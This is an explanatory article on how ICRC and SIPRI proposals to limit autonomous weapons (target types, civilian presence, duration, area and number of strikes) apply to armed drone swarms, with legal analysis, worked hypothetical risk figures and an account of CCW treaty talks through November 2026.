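# ICRC and SIPRI limits on autonomous weapons, applied to drone swarms

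## The two documents and when a drone swarm falls under them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than a gunner could react. In a drone swarm, the drones share information and adjust to one another, and an operator directs them as one unit. Some swarms are also AWS, which means one person can activate dozens of weapons without choosing any of their targets.

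Two documents set out limits on AWS that are relevant to such a swarm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works to protect the victims of armed conflict and has long helped to prepare new rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) does research on conflict, armaments and disarmament. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), by experts from the two bodies, describes what human control over an AWS should consist of in practice. The following May, the ICRC (2021) asked states to turn limits of this kind into binding law.

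### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) places its duties on people. The user of a weapon, meaning everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, is responsible for what the weapon does. In the legal sense, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Four rules on attacks matter most for autonomous weapon systems (AWS).

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, whatever its current use. A house or a bridge becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, and can stop being one within minutes. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers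 gain it once they are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture).

The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers any attack that the user has not directed at a specific military objective. It also covers attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at such an objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as IHL requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires users to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Users who discover that they have chosen an unlawful target, or that an attack would cause disproportionate harm, must also call it off or put it on hold.

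All of this calls for judgement about a particular target in particular surroundings, but the user of an AWS has to make that judgement at activation, before anyone knows what the weapon will strike. Boulanin and colleagues divide this difficulty into three parts. First, an AWS works from sensor readings and programmed indicators, while "excessive" harm has no numerical value. Second, circumstances may change between activation and strike. Third, users can limit only the effects they can foresee.

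### When a group of drones is an AWS

The ICRC distinguishes an autonomous weapon system (AWS) from other weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target. An AWS strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a pattern such as a shape, a heat source or a radar signature. Its user chooses the profile, and perhaps the valley in which the weapon will search, but not the specific truck or launcher it strikes. This test does not depend on the number of weapons or on whether they exchange data. The ICRC has not published a ruling on each way of flying multiple drones, so the classification below is an inference from its test.

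If pilots fly the drones and a person picks every target, the drones are remote-controlled weapons, however many are in the air. This applies whether forty pilots fly forty drones or one pilot flies them in turn, even if each drone steers itself over the last stretch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes from its definition of autonomous weapon systems any weapon whose only autonomy lies in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to a pre-defined target.

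If someone launches forty drones at once and each searches on its own for anything that fits its target profile, each drone is an AWS because nobody has chosen the specific targets. The drones are not a swarm, though, because they exchange no information, so two may dive at the same vehicle while a third finds none.

A swarm that allots targets among its members is harder to classify, because either a person or the software may have chosen those targets. If an operator marks forty vehicles on a screen and the software only decides which drone goes to which vehicle, a person has chosen every specific target, and by the ICRC's test the swarm is not an AWS. If the drones find the vehicles themselves, compare detections and divide them up, no person has chosen any of the vehicles, and the swarm is an AWS. A remote-controlled weapon can also become an AWS in flight, for example when a marked vehicle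 has driven off and the software redirects the drone to an unmarked vehicle that looks similar.

Boulanin and colleagues would treat a weapon as remote-controlled if it presents a list of targets for a person to choose from, or selects a target and waits for a person's approval, provided that the person really deliberates about the specific target. If the person only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, they regard the weapon as an AWS in disguise. An operator who receives forty requests for approval in quick succession may find it hard to deliberate about each target.

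### The 2020 report: three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They found that no single combination of measures would suit every case, and that the measures fall into three kinds.

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target, the area and duration of operation, and the weapon's effects. They include fail-safe mechanisms, for instance one that deactivates the weapon if it strays outside its boundary.
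- Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. The user can operate only where there are no civilians, or can exclude them with a declared zone at sea or with barriers and warnings on land.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon, veto a strike or deactivate it. Training and the design of the operator's screen belong here as well.

They expected that users would need all three kinds in most foreseeable circumstances, and that the others would have to compensate where one kind is weak. Their example of an adversary who jams the communication link applies to drones. Once the link is lost, users can no longer supervise the drones, and safety depends on whatever target limits and fail-safe mechanisms they set beforehand.

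The measures rest on a general requirement with two parts. The user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the particular surroundings where it operates, which requires understanding both the weapon and the place. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in the use of force in specific attacks, which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions.

A person can meet one part of the requirement without the other, but both are needed. A commander might know from long testing roughly how many vehicles a swarm will destroy in a stretch of desert, yet make no judgement about any one attack. An attentive operator with a veto might judge each strike as it comes up but have had little idea at launch what the drones would find.

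### The 2021 position: two prohibitions and four groups of restrictions

The ICRC recommended that states prohibit two categories of AWS altogether:

- unpredictable AWS, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects;
- AWS that people design or use to apply force against persons.

For all remaining AWS it recommended a combination of restrictions, in four groups:

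- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature;
- limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, where scale means the number of strikes;
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing AWS only where civilians and civilian objects are not present;
- requirements for human–machine interaction, notably effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

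The restrictions follow the 2020 scheme closely but split the controls on weapon parameters into two groups. The prohibitions go further than that scheme. Boulanin and colleagues had said only that weapons aimed at people were likely to need closer human control in all circumstances, possibly to the point of remote control, while the ICRC wanted such AWS ruled out. The words "such as" in the list make the strictest versions of the target and situation limits examples, which states could have softened without rejecting the recommendation.

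The 2020 report carries a disclaimer that its views are not the official views of SIPRI or the ICRC, and it leaves open whether limits should be rules, standards or best practices. The 2021 paper is official ICRC policy. The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits but had not taken a view on their legal form, and in this paper it said for the first time that they should be legally binding. But the ICRC cannot make law, so a commander who ignores one of its recommendations breaks the law only where existing IHL already contains the same limit.

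### What the ICRC and SIPRI say about swarms

The two documents contain very little about drone swarms. The 2020 report does not use the word "swarm", though Boulanin and colleagues warn that people over-trust automation more readily when they have to control several systems at once. The 2021 paper mentions swarms once, in a list of military benefits that proponents claim for AWS. Proponents argue that because an AWS needs no operator for the individual strike, armed forces can deploy more unmanned weapons with fewer people than remote control would require. The ICRC reported this reasoning and proposed no rule specific to swarms.

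In its 2025 paper, also an official position, the ICRC lists the development of swarming capabilities among the trends that risk eroding existing limits on the use of AWS. It warns that using anti-personnel AWS in swarms could amount to a denial of quarter, the prohibited practice of fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

Its most far-reaching passage concerns emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of many units and isn't programmed into any single one. A complex swarm may show such behaviour, and its developers could then describe its performance only as a spread of probabilities. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that AWS of this sort based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That would make them unlawful today, without a new treaty. The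 conclusion covers only systems based on machine learning. The ICRC does not say what holds for a swarm whose members follow fixed rules and whose behaviour engineers have tested extensively, though such a swarm would still have to meet every other limit.

### The treaty talks up to November 2026

States have discussed AWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drew up possible elements of a new instrument. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in late August, called the group's draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations and asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

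The ICRC wanted states to keep several elements in the draft, including a prohibition on using AWS whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and a set of specific measures for human judgement and control. It also pointed out that the draft did not ban AWS that target people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as earlier versions had. The draft therefore contained something close to the first of the 2021 prohibitions but none of the second. The ICRC supplied wording for both missing provisions, and this wording made the limit to military objectives by nature a requirement, where before it had been an example introduced by "such as".

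The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By then, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The organization's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, counts states that support some binding instrument, which is a looser commitment than readiness to negotiate from a given text. Both counts come from an organization that campaigns for binding rules.

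The CCW works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that it left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. For now, no treaty written for AWS in general binds the user of a swarm, who must still follow existing IHL and any rules the user's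 own state has made.

### Whether new law is needed

Some states think national measures are enough, as the ICRC acknowledged in 2021. There are good arguments for this view. IHL applies to every weapon regardless of technology. The parties to the CCW affirmed in 2019 that it applies to AWS and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) already obliges its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. States can also write detailed rules for their own forces. Boulanin and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense directive that sets requirements for the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons.

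Some experts at the Stockholm workshop argued that better engineering could one day overcome the difficulties autonomous weapon systems (AWS) pose for international humanitarian law (IHL), so users would need less control during an attack. Proponents also claim that AWS can be more precise than other weapons or comply with IHL better than people do. If they are right, a treaty that sets strict limits now could keep armed forces from using weapons that would spare civilians.

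The ICRC replies that existing IHL restricts AWS but does not provide all the answers, and that without new rules, armed forces' practice may weaken the protections that civilians and soldiers now have. It argues that the relevant comparison is between a person who uses a weapon against a target they chose and a person who uses an AWS against targets they did not specifically choose, rather than between human and machine. The second situation makes the effects of an attack even harder to foresee. In a later advocacy paper, the ICRC added that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, and that common rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns.

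The reply about the right comparison persuasively shows that an AWS adds a source of uncertainty, but not how much civilian harm results in a given setting compared with remote control. The 2021 paper offers no measurements of this. The two sides also disagree about less than their slogans suggest. A ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would largely spell out what IHL already requires. The ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature would be new law, since IHL permits attacks on combatants and on objects that have become military through their use. The ICRC asks for both additions so that the text "does not merely restate" existing IHL.

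### An example: one operator and 40 drones

The limits can be applied to a hypothetical case in which one operator directs a swarm of 40 armed drones. Each drone destroys itself when it strikes, so the swarm can carry out at most 40 strikes. The operation lasts one hour and the search area covers 100 square kilometres, or 2.5 square kilometres per drone if the drones spread out evenly.

Before launch, the operator loads a target profile and the boundary of the area. The drones search, pool what their sensors detect and divide the matching objects among themselves. The operator follows them over a radio link and can veto a strike or deactivate the swarm while the link holds. At the end of the hour, any drone that has not struck deactivates itself. No person chooses the specific targets, so this swarm is an AWS by the ICRC's test. This example leaves open for now what the profile describes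 and whether civilians are in the area, because whether the operator may launch depends on both.

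## Limits on targets and on where civilians may be present

### How a target profile triggers a strike

Before launch, someone has to create a target profile, which describes the target in terms a sensor can measure. The ICRC's 2025 paper lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic and electromagnetic signals. A profile for a type of tank might combine hull shape, engine heat and a range of speeds. While a drone searches, its software compares sensor readings with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the strike.

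A drone that works perfectly will still hit objects that are unlawful to attack if they fit its target profile. The sensor may also misread, the software may report a false match, and the warhead may miss, but engineers can reduce all of these errors.

Boulanin and colleagues trace this problem to the gap between sensor readings and legal judgement, which they call the "numbers" challenge. Proportionality is the clearest case, because there is no fixed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A drone might detect four cars near a rocket launcher, but deciding whether the likely deaths of the people in them would be excessive requires a legal judgement, and the answer may change as the battle develops. Commanders already use statistical tools to estimate harm, but many experts hold that these estimates can only inform that judgement, not replace it.

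The rule of distinction raises the same difficulty. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The sensor readings could be identical whether the thief acts for personal gain, and so keeps the protection of a civilian, or wants to help the enemy, and so loses it by taking a direct part in hostilities.

A user can still judge in advance that everything that fits a target profile is lawful to attack. This judgement is reasonable only if it would hold for every object that might trigger a strike. The limits on targets and surroundings are meant to ensure that it does.

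### Military objectives by nature

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship in service nearly always meets the first condition, but a requisitioned car meets it only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC's 2026 paper describes a bus that is carrying troops when the user launches the weapon but has returned to civilian service by the time of the strike.

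Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes assume at activation that everything matching the target profile will be lawful to attack, for instance if the profile captures only naval vessels or incoming missiles. They think this assumption would not hold for a bridge without real-time controls on its surroundings.

Military objectives by nature are also easier to recognize. A profile built on the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. But the ICRC warns in its 2025 paper that a profile for utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well match the trucks of fleeing civilians. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. The user of an AWS would have to resolve that doubt before launch, when nobody has yet seen the vehicles.

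The ICRC claims only that the restriction lowers the risk. An abandoned tank still matches the target profile, though destroying it may bring no military advantage. The restriction would also prevent AWS from attacking vans and pickups that carry enemy troops, although IHL permits attacks on those vehicles while they serve that purpose. Armed forces would have to choose such targets themselves, which is hard with drones if the enemy jams the radio link.

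In October 2025 the ICRC dropped the words "such as" and asked for a treaty that restricts both the design and the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Its proposed clause of August 2026 restricts only use. Read literally, it would let a state develop a swarm with a target profile for trucks as long as nobody used it.

### The proposed ban on AWS against persons

The legal argument for the ban is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy line to get help. A white flag has no agreed meaning either. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate.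 A target profile is unlikely to cover all these cases, and the user cannot assess people who have not yet come into the drones' view.

The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat situations in which AWS could be used against people without a significant risk of violating IHL. This allows for rare exceptions, perhaps an attack on a remote position whose defenders are all still fighting. The ban on using AWS against people would cover those cases too, but its justification there has to be mainly ethical.

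The ethical argument concerns human agency, moral responsibility and dignity. The ICRC points out in its 2021 paper that a person can hold fire even when the law allows them to shoot. The user of an autonomous weapon gives up that choice, and the victim dies without anyone having deliberated about them. Boulanin and colleagues add that programming the weapon to spare anyone under a white flag would not restore the user's ability to respond to the particular case.

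Artillery crews also kill people without deliberating about each one. Boulanin and colleagues would answer that the crew chooses a specific target, time and place, even when they are uncertain about what is happening on the battlefield. That difference is real, but it is smaller if a swarm searches a single trench for a few minutes. It will also matter less to people who judge a weapon only by its results and would accept an autonomous weapon that wrongly killed fewer people.

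The ICRC also has a practical concern that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and a target profile can hardly establish that force is the last resort.

The October 2025 paper proposes a ban on AWS "designed or used to attack humans directly". The August 2026 clause would prohibit developing or using AWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents persons. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

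### Crewed vehicles

The ICRC counts tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships as military objectives by nature, so its restriction on objects would allow an AWS to strike them even with people inside. The 2021 wording of the ban, which covered AWS used "to apply force against persons", left some doubt about whether it included an attack on a vehicle if the aim was to kill its crew. Under the 2026 wording, whether the ban applies depends on what triggers the strike. If the trigger is a hull shape and engine heat, the ban would not apply even if everyone in the tank died, because those features represent a vehicle. It would presumably apply if the target profile required a human heat signature in the driver's seat.

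This distinction does little to protect the crew, who may be wounded or trying to surrender inside a tank that still matches the profile. Boulanin and colleagues note that strictly requiring human reasoning about every use of force would generally rule out AWS, except perhaps against uninhabited military targets such as missiles. The ICRC says that its ethical concerns apply to all AWS that endanger people and are most acute for those that target people directly. The distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a tank's military character is stable and some armed forces already have AWS that attack tanks and warships.

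### Keeping civilians and AWS apart

Limits on targets do not protect people near a target. The ICRC therefore wants to confine AWS to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would remove the danger that a civilian bus might match a profile meant for personnel carriers, and the danger that a strike on a real personnel carrier might kill passers-by. It would also ease the "numbers" challenge, because a user who can expect no civilian harm has none to weigh against the military advantage.

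Users can meet this condition in remote places, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, or behind the fence of a military compound. Declaring an exclusion zone does not by itself clear an area of civilians, and those who stay despite a warning keep their civilian status. An evacuated village would not qualify either, because its houses are civilian objects. If applied strictly, the limit would keep AWS out of almost all fighting in towns.

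Boulanin and colleagues are less strict. When targets may be among civilians, they propose that the user compensate with real-time supervision and limits on time and area.

### The 40 drones in three settings

Suppose the 40 drones search an uninhabited desert for a type of military radar, and the target profile is an emission that no civilian radar produces. The radar is a military objective by nature, so it meets the limit on targets. The launch also meets the limit on situations of use if the operator has good grounds to believe that there are no civilians, including herders and travellers, anywhere in the 100 square kilometres. These two limits would then allow the launch, even though soldiers at the radars may die.

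As a hypothetical example, suppose the drones search for enemy supply trucks on a road that civilians also use. In an hour, 30 military and 200 civilian trucks pass. The software recognizes every military truck but mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military. It will report 34 matches, four of them civilian, and the swarm has enough drones to strike them all. If 1,000 civilian trucks passed instead, there would be 20 false matches beside the 30 correct ones. The danger to civilians therefore depends on the amount of civilian traffic as well as the error rate.

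The civilians on the road are enough to rule out this launch under the ICRC's limits. Existing IHL may forbid it too. The ICRC considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A target profile for armoured personnel carriers would satisfy the limit on targets and probably match fewer civilian vehicles, but the launch would still breach the limit on situations of use. Its lawfulness under existing IHL would depend on the expected harm from every possible strike.

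If the drones search for soldiers in a town, the launch breaks both limits. If the soldiers are in a trench far from any civilian, it breaks only the ban on targeting persons. Soldiers are lawful targets under existing IHL, but the user would have to ensure that the drones spared anyone wounded or surrendering. In all these settings, the operator could instead control the same drones remotely and choose each target.

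### Whether better sensors would make the limits unnecessary

A supporter of the technological approach would say that the truck example depends on the software's error rate. If the software misidentified only one civilian truck in 10,000, the swarm would strike one by mistake about once in every 50 such operations. Opponents of this view at the Stockholm workshop argued that IHL requires people to make contextual judgements however capable the weapon is. Both camps still agreed on the three kinds of control as a minimum.

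Better recognition would solve much of the problem of telling military trucks from civilian ones, but it would not show whether a civilian truck is carrying ammunition or furniture under its tarpaulin unless the drones had other information about the cargo. The ICRC also says that an AWS cannot reliably interpret an ambiguous gesture. Better systems could prove that wrong, but the ICRC's legal argument would still hold because the user would still have the duty to assess an attack. Commanders already rely on scouts whose reports they cannot check, but scouts, unlike an AWS, are people with their own duties under IHL.

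Proponents of AWS claim that these weapons would comply with the law better than humans. The ICRC replies that one should compare two ways in which people use weapons. Because armed forces can put the same improved sensors into weapons whose targets a person chooses, proponents have to show that an AWS would cause less unlawful harm than those weapons in a particular setting and against an enemy who tries to deceive the sensors. The ICRC argues that the existing rule of precautions may already require using a weapon that allows human intervention if it is feasible to use and would reduce civilian harm.

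The ICRC's claim that AWS weaken precision is an inference from how the weapons work, not a finding from trials or combat records. To justify strict limits by their results, the ICRC would also need evidence that people choosing targets under fire, with the same sensors, make fewer unlawful strikes than AWS do. The argument from dignity does not depend on such evidence, but it supports only the ban on targeting persons, not the exclusion of trucks or bridges as targets.

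### What AWS attack now

In May 2021 the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel AWS in use other than landmines. Sentry guns at some borders selected human targets, but as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorize each use of force.

This seemed to conflict with what a UN panel had just reported about fighting in Libya in March 2020. Article 36, an organization that works on weapons policy, quotes the passage in its commentary *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The panel reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked convoys and retreating forces, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that can hover over an area and then attack a target by exploding. The passage does not identify a strike in which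 a Kargu-2 selected a person by itself. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, report that the manufacturer, STM, said an operator controls the Kargu-2's missions, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

Bode and Watts also examined 24 types of loitering munition. Fourteen had anti-personnel target profiles, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers said that a person must authorize each strike, so these weapons did not appear to be in use as AWS. A software upgrade or a change of doctrine may be enough to remove that step, as the ICRC warned in 2021.

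In October 2025 the ICRC still wrote that armed forces use AWS against objects rather than persons. A claim that surfaced the following June would, if true, disprove this. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a *New Scientist* report based on the account of drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. According to that report, Ukrainian forces had tested drones near Bakhmut about two years earlier that lost contact with their operator on entering an area, then searched for and attacked targets by themselves. Dead Russian soldiers and destroyed equipment were found there afterwards. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, mentions a destroyed truck. Neither account makes clear whether the soldiers triggered the strikes or died because they were near a vehicle, and the proposed ban depends on that distinction. The technology has not come into wide use. In August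 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president still said the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the line into autonomous targeting of humans, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The evidence that AWS now attack a wider range of objects is firmer. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software chose the final target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

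Whether this drone was an AWS is debatable because its operators had chosen the station, but by these accounts nobody had chosen the specific object it was to hit. More accurate recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the three people, because the drone's navigation failed. The ban on targeting persons would not have applied, but the restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature would have ruled out the attack, as would the limit on situations of use.

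## Limits on duration, area and number of strikes

A user can comply fully with the limits on targets and surroundings when activating a drone swarm and still kill civilians 40 minutes later. The limits on duration, area and number of strikes are meant to keep the user's judgement correct until the last drone has struck or shut down. For example, a user may have good grounds at noon to believe that a valley holds enemy tanks and no civilians, but those grounds are weaker by one o'clock and weaker still for the next valley.

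### How a sound judgement goes out of date

Planners program an AWS on assumptions about the task, the targets and the place. These assumptions can become false between programming and activation, or between activation and strike. For example, soldiers may move out of a house, or civilians may walk up to a military radar. Boulanin and colleagues call this the context challenge. Choosing a type of target whose military status is stable, such as a radar, avoids the first problem, but civilians may still be nearby.

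The predictability challenge that the ICRC and SIPRI describe concerns both the weapon and the place where it is used. Machine learning makes a weapon's effects harder to foresee, but even a weapon that follows fixed rules ("if x happens, do y") is difficult to predict, because the result of each rule depends on what its sensors detect.

The longer an autonomous weapon operates, the more likely it is that protected people enter the area or that soldiers surrender, and the more ground it covers if it is mobile. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want strict limits on duration. For weapons that operate for long periods, they also want tighter limits on target profiles and area, and stricter requirements for fail-safe mechanisms. Users can program such limits into the weapon or impose them directly, for example by switching it off remotely.

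The ICRC wrote in 2021 that most AWS then in use ran autonomously only for short periods, and that many were fixed in place. Forty drones roaming over 100 square kilometres for an hour would depart clearly from that practice.

### When an attack begins

Several of the main IHL rules apply to "attacks", so it matters when an attack starts. On one view, it starts when the AWS detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it starts at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in direct danger, even before a sensor detects it. They draw on a 1982 survey in which members of a society of military lawyers generally felt that a landmine attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. The ICRC took the same position in October 2025 and pointed out that a 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone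 lays a mine.

The ICRC's view ties the start of the attack to a human decision. If the attack began only at detection, no person would be deciding anything when it began. The detection view still has some appeal, because it seems odd to say that the operator has carried out an attack if the drones circle over an empty desert for an hour and then shut down.

The ICRC defines activation as the point from which the system needs no further human intervention to select and engage targets, so activation can come later than take-off. An operator could fly the drones by remote control for half an hour and activate them at the edge of the search area. The decision to activate them would then rest on information half an hour more recent than if they had been activated at take-off.

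### One decision for 40 strikes

The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, however many strikes hit that target at once, rather than treating the swarm's whole hour of operation as a single attack. If four drones dive at one warship together, that is one attack. If 40 drones destroy 40 vehicles, the operator has launched 40 attacks with one decision, and all of them began at the same moment.

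Whether a swarm's strikes count as one attack or many, the decision to launch has to cover all of them. The ICRC says the user must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and the whole period of activation. But the count affects how the user may weigh military advantage. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole. If 40 strikes over an hour counted as one attack, a user might try to weigh the value of 39 destroyed tanks against the civilian deaths caused by the fortieth strike.

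The ICRC allows users to judge a strike in light of a larger attack only if the strikes belong together, for instance because they aim to destroy a single composite objective such as an air-defence system. The attack as a whole must also be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes by forty drones on the radars of one air-defence network might qualify as one attack. If the drones instead hunt any tanks they encounter, the user has to weigh each strike separately, and a strike on a tank beside a crowded bus stop could be unlawful even if the rest of the operation went well.

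In towns, a further obstacle is Article 51(5)(a) of the First Additional Protocol, which classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. The ICRC's October 2025 paper does not apply this article to autonomous weapons, and mentions area bombardment only to note that states extended the prohibition to mines.

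Whether the article would cover a swarm is debatable. A user who draws a boundary around a town with 40 scattered rocket launchers and makes one assessment for all of them has arguably treated them as one objective. The user could answer that each drone aims at a single launcher and leaves the streets in between alone, unlike carpet bombing. That answer would be more convincing if the user had assessed the surroundings of every launcher. But a user who knows that much could usually choose the targets individually, so the swarm would not need to be an AWS.

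### How the number of strikes became a limit

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues covered the number of strikes under the weapon's effects rather than under its own heading. They expected a user to know the type and number of munitions that the weapon can deliver in an attack, which is less demanding than limiting that number. In 2021 the ICRC named scale of use alongside duration and geographical scope, and gave as one purpose of these limits "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". It had observed a trend towards AWS that range over wider areas for longer and carry out multiple strikes. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC specified that scale includes the number of engagements.

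In the treaty talks, the expert group's December draft, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also included a clause under which states should restrict "the scale of the operation", including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of autonomous engagements. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to keep the draft's specific measures for human judgement and control, in paragraph 36(a) to (d), at their existing level of detail, but it proposed no wording of its own on duration, area or number.

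A limit on engagements per system depends on what counts as one system, which is unclear for a swarm. The expert group's final report describes a lethal AWS as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". By that description, 40 cooperating drones could be one system that carries out 40 engagements. They could also be 40 systems with one engagement each, in which case a limit of five engagements per system would never restrict a drone that destroys itself on its first strike. Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, argues that the combination that counts as the system may change with circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance.

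In one passage of its October 2025 paper, the ICRC counts strikes per operation, which avoids most of this difficulty. A commander could still split one operation into eight swarms of five drones and call each swarm a separate operation.

### What area and time do to the risk

These limits can strongly affect the danger to civilians, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that civilian vehicles that match the target profile appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, or on average one every 50 hours in each square kilometre. The expected number in an operation is this rate multiplied by the area and the duration. If the vehicles appear independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one appearing is 1 − e^(−expected number).

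| Area | Duration | Expected matching civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 2 | 86% |
| 100 km² | 5 minutes | 0.17 | 15% |
| 1 km² | 1 hour | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 km² | 5 minutes | 0.0017 | 0.17% |

These are the chances that a vehicle appears, and a drone would still have to find and strike it. They also exclude any vehicle already in the area at activation.

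Searching all 100 square kilometres for the full hour in windows of one square kilometre and five minutes would take 1,200 activations, and the expected number of vehicles would still be 2. Small windows do allow someone to check the ground before each activation and hold back if there is a bus on it, but one person could not do that 1,200 times in an hour. The limits would therefore make swarms less attractive to armed forces, which value them partly because they need so few people.

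The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. Civilians often move in bursts, for example when a whole village flees after hearing a rumour of an offensive. An average taken from quiet days would not reflect these bursts, and a long operation is more likely to coincide with one.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

The number of strikes matters even if no civilian vehicle matches the profile, because the software can also misread other objects. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong object. If the errors are independent, an operation with 40 strikes has a 33 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99^40) and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of five or more. With ten strikes, the chance of at least one error is just under 10 percent.

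Drones in a swarm are unlikely to make mistakes independently, because they may run identical software and they look at the same landscape in the same weather. If the software mistakes a certain type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, every drone that encounters one may make the same mistake. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can probably use it to fool the others.

In the extreme case, the software works perfectly in 99 operations out of 100 and fails in every drone in the remaining one. The average error rate per strike is still 1 percent, so a test report that gives only the average would look the same as if the drones' errors were independent. The chance of any error in an operation drops from 33 percent with independent errors to 1 percent, but when it happens all 40 strikes are wrong. A real swarm would probably fall between these two cases, and sharing data could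 move it closer to either one. A second drone that sees the object from another angle may correct the first, or it may simply accept the first drone's report.

A limit of ten strikes would make a mistake less likely if the drones' errors are independent. If the error is shared, its likelihood would stay at 1 percent, but it could cause at most ten wrong strikes instead of 40. The operator could also activate the drones in groups of ten and check the results before activating the next group, which might expose a repeated mistake early.

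Neither the ICRC nor Boulanin and colleagues make this calculation. But the ICRC requires users to understand any risk of error or malfunction in the particular circumstances, and the user of a swarm probably cannot do that without knowing whether the drones tend to fail together.

### Emergent behaviour and the ban on unpredictable AWS

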